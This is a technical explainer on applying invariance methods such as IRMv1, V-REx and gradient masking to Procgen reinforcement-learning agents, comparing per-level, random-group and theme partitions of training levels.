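| Episodes per level | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Levels missing from an average batch | 36 | 32 |
| Episodes per group, with ten groups of levels | 34 | 138 |

With one environment per level, each environment gets two or three episodes per update on average, and some get none. PPO divides each batch into eight minibatches. If the designer computes the penalty on one minibatch, each level contributes on average about 10 frames on the easy setting and 16 on the hard one.

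Over a full run of 200 million frames, the agent plays each of the 500 levels about 8,400 times. This repetition helps less than one might expect, because two plays of a level with the same policy differ only in that the policy chooses its actions partly at random. The plays become more alike as the policy becomes less random.

The effective sample size puts a number on the similarity between frames. Suppose some quantity, such as the error of the value function, has variance $\sigma^2$ at each frame, and its values $k$ frames apart have correlation $\rho^k$. For a long series, the variance of its average over $n$ frames is about

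$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1}\rho^k\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

An average of $N$ independent samples has variance $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the 47 frames of an episode count as about 2.5 independent frames, or 3.1 using the exact sum for a series this short. With $\rho = 0.5$, they would count as about 16.

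A correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames is plausible for the value function. PPO estimates the value error at each frame by summing the one-step prediction errors from that frame onwards, multiplying the error $k$ steps ahead by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. Procgen's settings are $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so the sums for neighbouring frames largely overlap. If the one-step errors are independent, the correlation between neighbours is $\gamma\lambda$, or about 0.95. The policy's gradient may be less correlated, because the agent draws each action separately.

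At $\rho = 0.9$, the 65,536 frames of a hard batch are equivalent to about 3,450 independent frames, or seven per level. Even seven is an overestimate, since all the frames from a level share the same layout.

### How noise inflates a variance penalty

Suppose the measured loss in environment $e$ is its true loss plus a sampling error, $\hat R_e = R_e + \eta_e$. The errors are independent between environments and average zero, and $\bar v$ is their average variance. With $m$ environments, the expected value of the measured variance is

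$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)\bar v.$$

V-REx therefore has a positive penalty even if the true losses are all equal. For an environment with $L$ levels and $n_{\text{eff}}$ effective frames per level, the sampling variance splits into two parts:

$$v = \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{level}}}{L}}_{\text{level part}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{frame}}}{L\,n_{\text{eff}}}}_{\text{frame part}}.$$

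Here $\sigma^2_{\text{level}}$ is the variance of the loss between levels of the same environment, and $\sigma^2_{\text{frame}}$ is the variance between frames of the same level. More frames reduce the contribution of $\sigma^2_{\text{frame}}$, but only more levels reduce that of $\sigma^2_{\text{level}}$.

The next table applies this to one hard batch, with an invented level variance of 1 and frame variance of 4.

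| Partition of 500 levels | Level part | Frame part | Frame part with ten times the frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level per environment | 1 | 0.58 | 0.058 |
| Ten groups of 50 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| Two themes of 250 | 0.004 | 0.0023 | 0.0002 |

The level part counts as noise if the environment stands for more than its training levels. The penalty is meant to find features that work in new levels, and one level's loss is weak evidence about the levels it represents. If the designer cared only about the 500 training levels, each level's average loss would be a fact about that level rather than noise. During training, errors from individual frames change from batch to batch and tend to cancel, but a level's peculiarities return each time the agent plays it, so the network can learn them.

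The invented game with the painted arrow shows how many levels a partition by theme needs. Suppose that, across all the levels the generator could produce, cue A (the arrow) has a success rate of 90% in the forest and 60% in the desert, and cue B (the wider ledge) has a success rate of 80% in both. If the designer draws $L$ levels per theme, the expected variance of the measured success rates across the two themes is $0.0225 + 0.0825/L$ for A and $0.08/L$ for B.

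| Levels per theme | Cue A (spurious) | Cue B (stable) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.040 |

The spurious cue, the arrow, is easy to identify with 100 levels per theme. But with only two levels per theme, chance alone gives the stable cue a penalty larger than 0.0225, the real difference that makes the arrow spurious. Splitting levels by several factors at once, such as theme and enemy type, can easily make environments this small.

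Noise of this kind can suppress useful features. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) measured this effect for a penalty on differences between the environments' average features. The stable feature had the same true average in every environment, so its penalty should have been zero. With 256 samples per environment and a penalty weight of 100, chance differences gave it a penalty coefficient of about 2.86, compared with 0.2 for weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights. With 8,192 samples per environment, the chance penalty fell to about 0.05, and the model suppressed the stable feature less. These figures are averages over only five data sets per sample size. A group of 50 Procgen levels receives about 6,550 frames in a hard batch, but at $\rho = 0.9$ they count as only 345 independent samples, which is much closer to the 256-sample case.

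### Squared gradients and the two-batch remedy

IRMv1 has the same problem because it squares an estimate. Let $g$ be the true derivative of the loss in one environment and $\hat g$ its estimate from a batch. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g),$$

so the penalty is positive on average even when $g = 0$. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by estimating the derivative twice, from two random minibatches of the same environment, and multiplying the results. If the two estimates are independent,

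$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1 \hat g_2] = \mathbb{E}[\hat g_1]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g_2] = g^2,$$

and the bias disappears. Their sample code shuffles the environment's data and takes every second example for one estimate and the rest for the other.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies the same identity to single examples. It divides each environment's data into pairs, multiplies the two derivatives in each pair and averages the products. The penalty is then a plain average, which is easy to analyse, but near $g = 0$ this estimate is much noisier than multiplying the averages of two halves of the data. Suppose a single derivative has variance $\sigma^2$ and the environment has 200 independent samples. Squaring the overall average gives a bias of $0.005\sigma^2$. Multiplying the averages of two halves removes the bias and has a standard deviation of $0.01\sigma^2$.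 With 100 separate pairs, the standard deviation is $0.1\sigma^2$, twenty times the bias that the pairing removes.

The same method works for V-REx. The designer measures each environment's loss on two independent halves of its data and replaces the variance with the covariance between the two sets of losses. For both penalties, a single estimate can be negative, and a model that minimises it repeatedly on the same split could lower it by making the two halves disagree. With its Procgen settings, PPO goes over each batch three times, so the designer should at least draw a new split for every pass.

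More seriously, two batches of frames from one level are not independent. An unusual jump in the level shifts both estimates in the same direction. The two estimates are $\hat g_1 = g + u + \epsilon_1$ and $\hat g_2 = g + u + \epsilon_2$, where $u$ is the level's deviation from the environment's true derivative $g$ and the $\epsilon$ terms are frame noise. Even if $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are independent, the expected product is $g^2 + \mathrm{Var}(u)$. When an environment has $L$ levels and both batches contain all of them, $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ is the level part of the variance described earlier.

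Randomly splitting individual frames into two halves doesn't make the frame noise independent between the halves, since neighbouring frames have correlated noise and often land in opposite halves. For a long series with $\rho = 0.9$, frame noise adds $19\sigma^2/n$ to the plain squared gradient, and about $18\sigma^2/n$ remains after the split. The split works for photographs, but here it removes only about a nineteenth of what frame noise adds.

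| How the two batches arise | Bias from frames | Bias from levels |
|---|---|---|
| No split, one average squared | Remains | Remains |
| Random split of frames | About 95% remains at $\rho = 0.9$ | Remains |
| Different episodes from the same levels | Disappears | Remains |
| Different levels | Disappears | Disappears |

Giving each half different levels is the best choice, but it requires at least two levels per environment. With one level per environment, the designer can only split by episode, and many batches don't allow even that. If the game picks levels at random, about 24% of levels on the hard setting and nearly half on the easy setting appear fewer than twice in a batch.

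### Averaging, sampling and larger batches

A running average for each environment reduces frame noise without collecting more data at each update. After every batch, the designer keeps a share $\beta$ of the old average and adds $1-\beta$ of the new measurement. If the batches are independent and the model is fixed, this multiplies the noise variance by $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, so $\beta = 0.9$ reduces it by a factor of 19. But the model changes during training. Procgen's PPO makes 24 gradient steps per batch, and with $\beta = 0.9$ the measurements in the average have a mean age of nine batches. A change in the policy can then look like a difference between environments, especially if some levels have not appeared for a while.

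The same trade-off appears in *Machine Learning the Entropy to Estimate Free Energy Differences without Sampling Transitions* (2025), a physics paper that trains a network to estimate mutual information. The gradient becomes biased when computed on small batches. A running average over past batches lowered the variance but left some bias. The paper kept the running average and added a large batch size, which required more computation but introduced no further bias. A running average should be less reliable for a game-playing agent because the agent's data depends on a changing policy, while the paper's data did not.

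Larger batches also mean fewer policy updates for the agent. With ten times as many frames per batch and the same total of 200 million, PPO would make about 300 updates instead of 3,000. Cobbe and colleagues tried other batch sizes for their ordinary PPO agents and found no obvious gains, so the benefit to the penalty alone would have to make up for the lost updates.

The designer can also sample by environment, for example by filling each batch with only 50 of the 500 levels. Each sampled level then gets about 28 episodes instead of 2.8, which reduces its frame noise tenfold and makes it easy to split the data by episode. But the ordinary loss is then computed on only a tenth of the levels at each update, which may matter a good deal in Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues found that Rainbow, another reinforcement learning algorithm, was unstable there at first, and suspected that the diversity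 of the levels made its gradients noisy. Averaging gradients over eight parallel workers greatly improved its performance. Filling each batch from only a few levels would tend to make the gradients noisier.

None of these methods reduces the level part. A running average over a thousand plays of one level measures that level precisely but gives no information about any other.

### More environments or more data in each

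Ahuja and colleagues calculated how many samples IRM needs in total. They allow the average squared gradient a small slack, choose among a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of linear predictors, and let $L'$ bound the derivative for any single example. If the environments are diverse enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen predictor lies within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal stable one, provided the number of independent samples exceeds

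$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

The distance is $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. With $L' = 1$, a thousand candidate predictors, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 17,000 samples. Bounds like this are worst cases, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice. Still, if a level counts as one sample, Procgen's 500 levels are far below 17,000.

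The formula for ordinary training has a similar form, but a large sample doesn't always help. If spurious features are effects of the answer, or share a hidden cause with it, ordinary training keeps using them however much data it has. Under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes between environments and the best answer to each input stays the same, ordinary training and IRM approach the right predictor at similar rates.

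Ahuja and colleagues tested both situations with coloured digits. They split the training images into two environments of equal size, in which colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time. In the test images, it agreed 10% of the time. The table shows the error rate on the test images, in percent.

| Training images in total | IRM, colour an effect of the label | Ordinary training, same data | IRM, covariate shift | Ordinary training, same data |
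|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77 | 78 | 43 | 47 |
| 5,000 | 75 | 75 | 29 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 75 | 15 | 16 |
| 30,000 | 50 | 70 | 11 | 10 |
| 60,000 | 33 | 72 | 10 | 8 |

When colour was an effect of the label, IRM did no better than ordinary training until each environment had somewhere between 2,500 and 5,000 images. With 60,000 images in total, it made less than half as many errors as ordinary training. When a hidden common cause linked colour and label, IRM's advantage also appeared between 5,000 and 10,000 images, but its error was still 45% at the end.

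The threshold depends heavily on the size of the model. In a regression task with ten input variables and a linear model, IRM did better than ordinary training with 50 samples, with a squared distance from the true weights of 0.82 compared with 1.57. An agent's network that reads pixels is much closer in size to the digit classifier, or larger. If each level counts as one sample, ten groups of 50 levels are far below the range in which the digit classifier began to benefit.

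It isn't obvious which of these situations game levels resemble. When an agent imitates an expert who acts only on what the screen shows, the same picture calls for the same action in every level. This is covariate shift, and more data should not give IRM an advantage. However, Ahuja and colleagues' result for this case assumes that every environment contains all possible inputs, and one level shows only a tiny fraction of a game's pictures. If important information is off the screen, as when an arrow hints at a route the agent can't see, the relation between picture and action can differ between environments, and IRM can help more.

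Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, asks how the number of environments affects the amount of data each one needs. For $E$ environments with an average of $N$ independent samples each, Zheng's criterion is

$$N \ge \frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2 E} + \frac{\kappa\, d_{vc}}{\epsilon\, m}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the target for the excess loss, $d_{vc}$ measures the capacity of the model, $m$ describes how clearly the two classes separate, and $\chi$ and $\kappa$ are treated as constants. As $E$ grows, each environment needs fewer samples, but never fewer than the second term. With the constants from one of Zheng's illustrations and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the criterion becomes $N \ge 921/E + 50$. Ten environments need 142 samples each, or about 1,400 in total, while 500 environments need 52 each, or about 26,000 in total.

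This result applies to ordinary training on independent samples, without an invariance penalty, and Zheng ran no experiments. The proof also assumes that one classifier fitted to all the environments together has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers that each fit their own environment best. Normally the separate classifiers have the lower loss, so the assumption holds only if a single classifier is best in every environment. Setting a minimum amount of data per environment is still a reasonable idea, but the numbers are at most illustrations.

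*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* supports that idea with a different argument. Its method estimates the relation between features and answer separately in each environment. These estimates are biased when each environment has only a few samples. Making the environments larger removes the bias, but adding more of the same size does not. The paper therefore suggests either limiting the number of features the model may use or merging similar conditions into one environment, which leaves fewer environments to compare. Its study of genes pooled the samples from all the gene perturbations into a single environment. For a designer with 500 levels and under three episodes of each per batch, merging levels is more practical, since a network that reads pixels has no short list of features to limit.

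## Treating each level as its own environment

The simplest partition makes every level its own environment, so it needs no rule for grouping levels. It also needs no manual labeling, since the training program chooses the seed of each episode and can record it. The hard Procgen setting then provides 500 environments, instead of the two that a split into two themes would give. The designer also doesn't have to guess whether the background, the enemies or the layout will mislead the agent, because all of them vary from level to level.

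Treating each level as its own environment leaves very little data per environment, so noise can dominate the penalty. A second problem would remain even with far more data from each level.

### When the best policy is a memorised one

Invariant risk minimization requires the same final predictor to be the best choice in each environment. In an environment of 250 forest levels, the best policy copes with forests in general. If the environment is a single level, which always responds to the same actions in the same way, the best policy may be a fixed sequence of button presses.

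Bertran and colleagues describe this conflict in their Lemma 3. Let $V^I_\pi$ be the average value of policy $\pi$ on the training levels $I$, and $V_\pi$ its value on the whole game. The agent can base its actions on a general belief $b$, an estimate of the game's hidden state given everything it has observed. It can also use a level-specific belief $b^I$, an estimate of which training level it is in and which actions have led to this point. If $\pi^I$ is the best policy for the training levels that uses $b^I$, then

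$$\max_{\pi(a \mid b^I)} V^I_\pi \;\ge\; \max_{\pi(a \mid b)} V^I_\pi, \qquad \max_{\pi(a \mid b)} V_\pi \;\ge\; V_{\pi^I}.$$

So recognising the level never lowers the best achievable score on the training levels, but the resulting policy never does better on the whole game than the best general policy. The scores can be equal in both comparisons. The lemma shows that the conflict is possible, and its size depends on the game.

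The conflict is large in their bandit example, described earlier, where each level fixes in advance which of 20 actions give a reward at each step. An agent that has memorised a level collects a reward at 97% of its steps. If it picked randomly among the rewarded actions when memorising, the same sequence earns a reward at only about 35% of the steps in a new level. Always taking the action that is rewarded most often earns a reward at 80% of steps in both levels.

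An invariance constraint with one environment per level doesn't rule out the memorised policy. Whether a representation satisfies the constraint depends on what its features reveal:

| Features reveal | Same best policy in every level? | Steps with a reward, training levels | Steps with a reward, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, if the levels are long | 80% | 80% |
| The step number | No | 80% | 80% |
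| The step number and the level | Yes | 97% | 35% |

With no features, the best single action is the same in every long level, so the constraint holds. Adding the step number violates it, because the best action at step 12 differs between levels. If the features also identify the level, a single lookup table is optimal everywhere and the constraint holds again, but only trivially, because no two environments share an input that the penalty could compare. Of the two representations that satisfy the constraint, the one that memorises has the higher training return, so optimising the full objective selects it.

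Imitation learning weakens this objection. If an expert plays all levels by the same rule, the best prediction in any level is the action that rule gives. The network can still memorise which action goes with which training image, but a shortcut that works in only one level gives no better predictions than the rule does. The main experiment with one environment per level uses imitation learning.

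### Keeping only the gradients on which levels agree

That experiment comes from *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates its idea with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner drew arrows for the right moves in one book, and another wrote out the solutions by hand in the other. A student can solve every puzzle in both books by learning to read the arrows and the handwriting, or by learning chess, but only learning chess helps with a third book. Ordinary training averages the gradients from all the data, so it can learn a shortcut that works in only one book.

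Their alternative, the AND-mask, changes each update as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each of the $d$ environments in the batch.
2. For each weight in the network, count how many of these gradients are positive and how many are negative.
3. Keep the weight's gradient if the two counts differ by at least $\tau d$, where the threshold $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1.
4. Average the gradients as usual, set those that failed the test to zero, and update the network.

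In symbols, the mask for weight $j$ is

$$[m_\tau]_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \big|\sum_{e=1}^{d} \mathrm{sign}\big([\nabla R_e]_j\big)\big| \ge \tau d,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten environments and $\tau = 0.6$, at least eight gradients must have the same sign. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary training, and a threshold of 1 requires all the signs to agree. The mask adds no term to the loss, so it isn't strictly an invariance penalty. Parascandolo and colleagues first considered the geometric mean of the gradients, which is small whenever one of them is small, but it is undefined when signs differ, and a single zero would stop all learning for that weight. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each weight's update, which would undo most of the geometric mean's effect on the update's size.

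The mask works better with many environments. If the signs were coin flips, a weight would pass the eight-out-of-ten test 11% of the time. With 50 environments and the same threshold, it would pass about once in 42,000 times. Parascandolo and colleagues prove that when gradients are pure noise, the expected squared size of the ordinary average falls in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of environments, while that of the masked average falls exponentially in $d$ for any threshold above 0.

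Filtering out noise is easier than telling a spurious cue from a stable one. In the invented game with the painted arrow, each level contains one choice, so its gradient always pushes the model towards a cue that is correct there and away from one that is wrong. For a simple linear model, a cue with success rate $p$ therefore has an agreement of $2p - 1$ throughout training. The agreement is 0.5 for the arrow (spurious), 0.6 for the wider ledge (stable), and 1 for "go right". A threshold of 0.55 happens to remove the arrow and keep the ledge. But the other stable cue, which is correct in 70% of the levels in each theme, has an agreement of only 0.4, so any threshold that keeps it also keeps the arrow. Like the variance penalty, the per-level mask ranks cues by how often they are correct overall.

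The same mask works differently with one environment per theme. If a model follows only the arrow, both themes at first push its confidence up. Above 60%, the desert levels push it down while the forest levels still push it up, so a mask that requires both themes to agree stops it there. Confidence in the ledge can rise to its true rate of 80%.

Parascandolo and colleagues accept that their notion of invariance is stricter than the one behind invariant risk minimization. In the cow example, they argue that pictures from a second country are unnecessary, because if grass appears in only 80% of the cow pictures, it can't be what makes something a cow. They also concede that if some pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow, the method may begin to discard the features of real cows.

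### The tests on images and on CoinRun

Parascandolo and colleagues treated each example as its own environment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network in batches of 80 images, once with the true labels and once with random labels. The ordinary network memorised the random labels, but raising the mask's threshold slightly prevented this. With the true labels, the masked network still learned and generalised. In another run, they shuffled a quarter of the labels. The ordinary network memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then fell. The masked network mostly predicted the correct class even for the mislabelled training images, and its test accuracy rose slowly but steadily. The best threshold was 0.2, which required 48 of the 80 images in a batch to agree.

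This is good evidence that the mask prevents a network from memorising single examples, which is part of what a designer wants for single levels. It is weaker evidence about themes, because random labels are unrelated to each other, while a forest background may go with the same action in dozens of levels.

One experiment tested shared shortcuts on artificial data with 32 environments of 1,280 examples each. Two of the input numbers lay on intertwined spirals that determined the class, and 32 others offered an easier shortcut that differed between environments. Only the masked network reached perfect accuracy on test data with random shortcuts. Invariant risk minimization was among the methods that did not. The experimenters knew the true environments and gave each of them plenty of data. A network with ordinary training also learned to use the spirals once it had 1,024 environments, much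 as Procgen agents close most of their generalization gap when they train on thousands of levels.

For CoinRun, Parascandolo and colleagues chose imitation learning because it is simpler than reinforcement learning. They first trained an expert with PPO for 400 million steps on the full distribution of levels, so it had no small training set to memorise. They then collected 1,000 states from the expert's play in each of 64 levels, along with the probability the expert assigned to each action. They trained a second network to reproduce these probabilities and tested it on 2,000 states, each from a different new level.

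Standard software adds up the gradients within a batch before a program can conveniently compare them, so the experiment used a version of the mask that works over time. Each batch came from one randomly chosen level, and training went through all 64 levels once per epoch. For each weight, the program kept a running average of the gradient's sign,

$$a \leftarrow \beta_3\, a + (1-\beta_3)\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

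and updated the weight only when $|a| \ge \tau$. The rest of the optimiser was ordinary Adam.

This version compares fewer levels than it seems to. In the five best runs, $\beta_3$ was between 0.65 and 0.86, which makes the average about as precise as a plain average over 5 to 13 levels. The thresholds in those runs were between 0.36 and 0.47, so roughly 15% to 30% of the weights would pass at any moment even if the signs were coin flips. The search therefore led to a mild filter, far from requiring all 64 levels to agree.

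The masked networks reproduced the expert's probabilities on new levels better than the ordinary ones did. However, the comparison takes the ten best of 1,024 runs for each method and uses the lowest test loss each one reached. This weakens the result, because taking a run's lowest test loss amounts to stopping training when the network does best on the test levels. Ranking the runs by test loss then uses the same levels again, so none remain for an unbiased estimate. If 1,024 runs differed only by luck, we would expect the best to be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the average. Both methods benefit from this selection, but not necessarily equally, since the search with the mask could also adjust $\tau$ and $\beta_3$. The ten best runs also didn't all repeat one setting, so the spread among them doesn't show how reliably the mask would help someone who tuned it without seeing the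 test levels.

The experiment also didn't measure how many coins the copied policies collected. It suggests that sign agreement between single levels can help imitation, but it doesn't show what would happen when the agent learns from its own rewards and memorisation increases them.

### Limiting what the agent knows about the level

If memorisation depends on recognising the level, a designer could try to prevent that recognition. The generalization bound by Bertran and colleagues gives a reason to try, because it tightens as the policy carries less information about its training levels. The version given earlier, with the mutual information inside the square root, comes from the paper's appendix, which contains the proof, and later papers also use it. The main text prints the mutual information outside the root. If policy values span a range of 10, then with 200 levels and a mutual information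 of 5.3, the bound is 2.3 with the information inside the root and 5.3 with it outside.

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, turned this into something measurable. They recorded the activations $b(o)$ in the last layer that the policy and the value function share, and trained a linear classifier $p_\theta$ to guess from them which level the agent was playing. For $|L|$ equally likely levels, their estimate of the information is

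$$I(L;b) \approx \ln |L| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta\big(i_n \mid b(o_n)\big),$$

where $i_n$ is the true level of observation $o_n$. With 200 levels, a perfect classifier gives $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$, and one that spreads its guesses evenly gives 0. A linear classifier may miss information that a more complex one would find, so the estimate tends to be too low.

They trained PPO agents on all 16 Procgen games with 200 levels each. Under ordinary sampling of levels, the classifier identified the correct level 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Across games and sampling strategies, the estimated information correlated with the generalization gap at 0.6 (0.5 by Kendall's rank correlation). Part of this correlation may come from differences between games, since a game with more distinctive levels could have both more information and a larger gap.

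Comparing sampling strategies comes closer to a controlled test. When training favoured levels on which the value function still made large errors, the classifier's accuracy fell to 35%, the generalization gap shrank and test scores improved. When training directly favoured levels that were hard for the classifier to recognise, accuracy fell to 19% and the gap was the smallest of all, but the agents learned much less and had the worst test scores. A small gap is therefore a poor target by itself, since an agent that has learned nothing also has no gap.

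The theoretical support is also weaker than it looks, because the two papers use different quantities in the same formula. Bertran and colleagues measure how much the finished policy depends on which levels were in the training set, whereas Garcin and colleagues measure how well the agent's activations identify the level it is currently playing. The second quantity is zero for an agent trained on a single level, because there is only one level to identify, so the formula gives a gap of zero. Yet in the bandit example, such an agent drops from 97% to 35%. The case for the classifier's estimate therefore rests on the measured correlation.

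### When level identity is harmless or useful

Features can reveal the level and still be invariant, as long as the good action doesn't depend on the level. For example, an agent can recognize that it is in a forest and still jump over obstacles exactly as it would in a desert. The classifier's 49% accuracy shows that the network contains information about the level, but not that the policy uses it.

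A good policy unavoidably carries some information about the level. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and must accept good parts and reject defective ones. The most compact useful feature is a single bit, "good" or "defective". Suppose 10% of the parts are defective in one level and 30% in another. A defective part is then mild evidence for the second level, and the bit carries about 0.03 nats of information about the level, out of a possible 0.69. To remove this information, the agent would have to misjudge some parts. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues prove that the same happens whenever observations reveal something about the level and some feature is more common in one level than overall. In a platform game, it would be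 enough for one level to require more jumps than another.

The value function needs level information more than the policy does. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus compare two levels of the Procgen game Ninja whose first frames differ only in decoration. The right move is the same in both, but a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other, so the discounted returns differ. A per-level penalty on the value error would penalize features that describe both first frames correctly. Their own method, IDAAC, trains the policy's features to hide which of two frames came first, rather than which level they came from. Garcin and colleagues found that, compared with a shared network, using separate networks in Procgen reduced level information by 20% in the policy network and increased it by 35% in the value network.

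Published tests of IRMv1 or V-REx with one Procgen level per environment are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. In the closest recent work, *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) use the free level labels in the opposite way. They give the level's index to the value function (the critic) and withhold it from the policy (the actor). They explain why with an example of an easy and a hard level that look the same to the agent. In the easy level, the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.9. In the hard level, the right action is worth 0.2 and the wrong one 0. As the policy improves, a shared value function settles near 0.6, the average of the two levels. The wrong action in the easy level then appears to be 0.3 better than expected, and the right action in the hard level 0.4 worse.

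Over many samples these errors cancel within each level and leave the expected policy gradient unchanged. With two or three episodes per level they often won't cancel, so a per-level penalty or mask on the policy gradient could treat levels that differ only in difficulty as if they required different actions.

Liu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on 600 new ones. A value function with a separate output for each level raised the average normalised return on the new levels by 40.8%, with higher scores in 14 of the 16 games. A lighter version, which only rescales and shifts the value function's features for each level, raised it by 21.2%. In BipedalWalker, a task in which a simulated robot walks over generated terrain, they gave the level number to the policy as well as the value function, and returns collapsed on both the training and the test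 terrains. If a designer has only level numbers, using them in the value function is so far the better-tested option.

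## Grouping levels at random

A designer who has only a list of seeds can avoid single-level environments by randomly assigning the levels to a few groups, which doesn't require judging which features of a level matter. With 500 levels and ten groups, each environment holds 50 levels and receives about 138 episodes per batch on the hard Procgen setting, compared with two or three for a single-level environment.

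Each group is also a small sample of the whole game. The best policy for one level can be a fixed list of button presses, but no single list works in 50 levels. An agent can still learn to recognise 50 levels one by one, and Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting even with larger training sets.

### Why more data per group doesn't sharpen the penalty

Suppose the designer deals $N$ levels into $m$ equal groups. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance between single levels of whatever the penalty compares, such as a cue's success rate or the average loss. The expected variance between the groups is then

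$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{groups}}\big] = \frac{m-1}{N-1}\,\sigma^2.$$

With $m = N$ this is the per-level penalty. With ten groups of 50, the penalty is 9/499 of the per-level one, or 1.8%. The fraction is the same for every feature, so random groups shrink all the penalties in proportion without changing their ranking. In the invented game with 200 levels, the painted arrow (spurious) had a per-level variance of 0.1875 and the wider ledge (stable) had 0.16. Ten random groups reduce these to about 0.0085 and 0.0072, which separates the two cues no better than before. As the groups grow, their mixes of levels become more alike and both numbers approach zero.

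Frame noise shrinks by the same factor, and so do differences in difficulty. Larger environments therefore don't help here, although they do in a partition by theme, where the real difference between themes remains. *ZIN* (2022), a supervised-learning paper, makes the general point that invariant learning needs data divided according to its underlying heterogeneity.

Random grouping reverses the earlier advice to compute a penalty from two halves of each environment that contain different levels. With random groups, the penalty measures only chance differences between levels, so if the halves contained different levels, the covariance that replaces the variance in V-REx would average exactly zero. A designer who wants to penalise reliance on particular levels has to keep the same levels in both halves and split the episodes between them.

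### Tricks that work on only a few levels

Suppose level 17 has a gap where a blind running jump happens to be safe. Only one of the ten groups contains that level, so a policy fitted to that group may learn the jump while policies fitted to the other nine do not. Random groups can expose this kind of memorisation, but not reliance on the arrow.

A single network trained on all ten groups can learn a separate trick for each level, such as the blind jump for level 17. The loss is then low in all ten groups, and both IRMv1 and V-REx give almost no penalty. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026), also from supervised learning, states that a penalty on differences between environments constrains the network only if the inputs predict the environment label to some useful degree. With random groups, a network can predict the label only for levels it has learned to recognise.

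The gradient mask described earlier should work better with random groups. If a weight is useful only for recognising level 17, one group pushes it consistently and the other nine push it at random. At least eight of the ten groups then agree on a direction about 11% of the time, no more often than they would by chance. The painted arrow passes this test easily at the start of training, because it is right more often than wrong in about 99% of groups of 20 levels. So a mask over random groups should filter out level-specific tricks and let shared shortcuts through. This prediction rests only on arithmetic, since the CoinRun experiment with the mask used single levels.

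The main published work instead gives each group its own policy, so that no single policy can memorise every level.

### Ten policies on one shared network

Bertran and colleagues call their method an instance-agnostic policy ensemble. They tested it on CoinRun, training for 256 million frames:

1. Split the 500 training levels into ten subsets. They name no criterion for the split and assume only that each subset is large enough to be representative of the game.
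2. Pass every observation through one shared network with a memory, which produces a summary $b$ of what the agent has seen so far.
3. Give each subset its own policy $\pi_m(a \mid b)$ and its own value function, each a single layer on top of the shared network.
4. Average the ten policies into a consensus, $\bar\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_m \pi_m(a \mid b)$, and let it play all the training levels.
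5. Use the data from a level to update only the policy and value function of that level's subset, plus the shared network.
6. Play new levels with the consensus policy.

In step 5, a policy learns from actions that the consensus chose. To correct for this, the program weights the data by how likely the policy was to take those actions relative to the consensus, and keeps the weights between one half and two. A small penalty on the size of the network's parameters makes the shared part less likely to store facts about single levels.

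The averaging makes memorised tricks less useful. If the policy for level 17's subset always makes the blind jump and the other nine policies make it 20% of the time, the consensus jumps with probability $(1 + 9 \times 0.2)/10 = 0.28$. The agent therefore plays the level cautiously most of the time, and its training data come mostly from that play.

The coin is worth 10, so a return of 8.23 means the agent reached it in about 82% of episodes. Cutout, in the third row, covers random patches of the picture during training.

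| Method | Return on training levels | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 ± 0.09 | 7.47 ± 0.25 |
| Weight penalty | 9.56 ± 0.14 | 7.49 ± 0.22 |
| Weight penalty and Cutout | 9.36 ± 0.15 | 7.99 ± 0.20 |
| Ensemble with weight penalty | 9.54 ± 0.13 | 8.23 ± 0.18 |
| Unlimited training levels | 9.14 ± 0.14 | 9.05 ± 0.23 |

The ensemble closes about half of the gap between the baseline and the agent with unlimited levels. It used the weight penalty but not Cutout, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, which it beats by 0.74. It beats Cutout by only 0.24, which is close to the reported spreads. Its action probabilities on new levels were also the closest to those of the agent with unlimited levels, with an average divergence of 0.10, compared with 0.15 for Cutout and 0.57 for the baseline.

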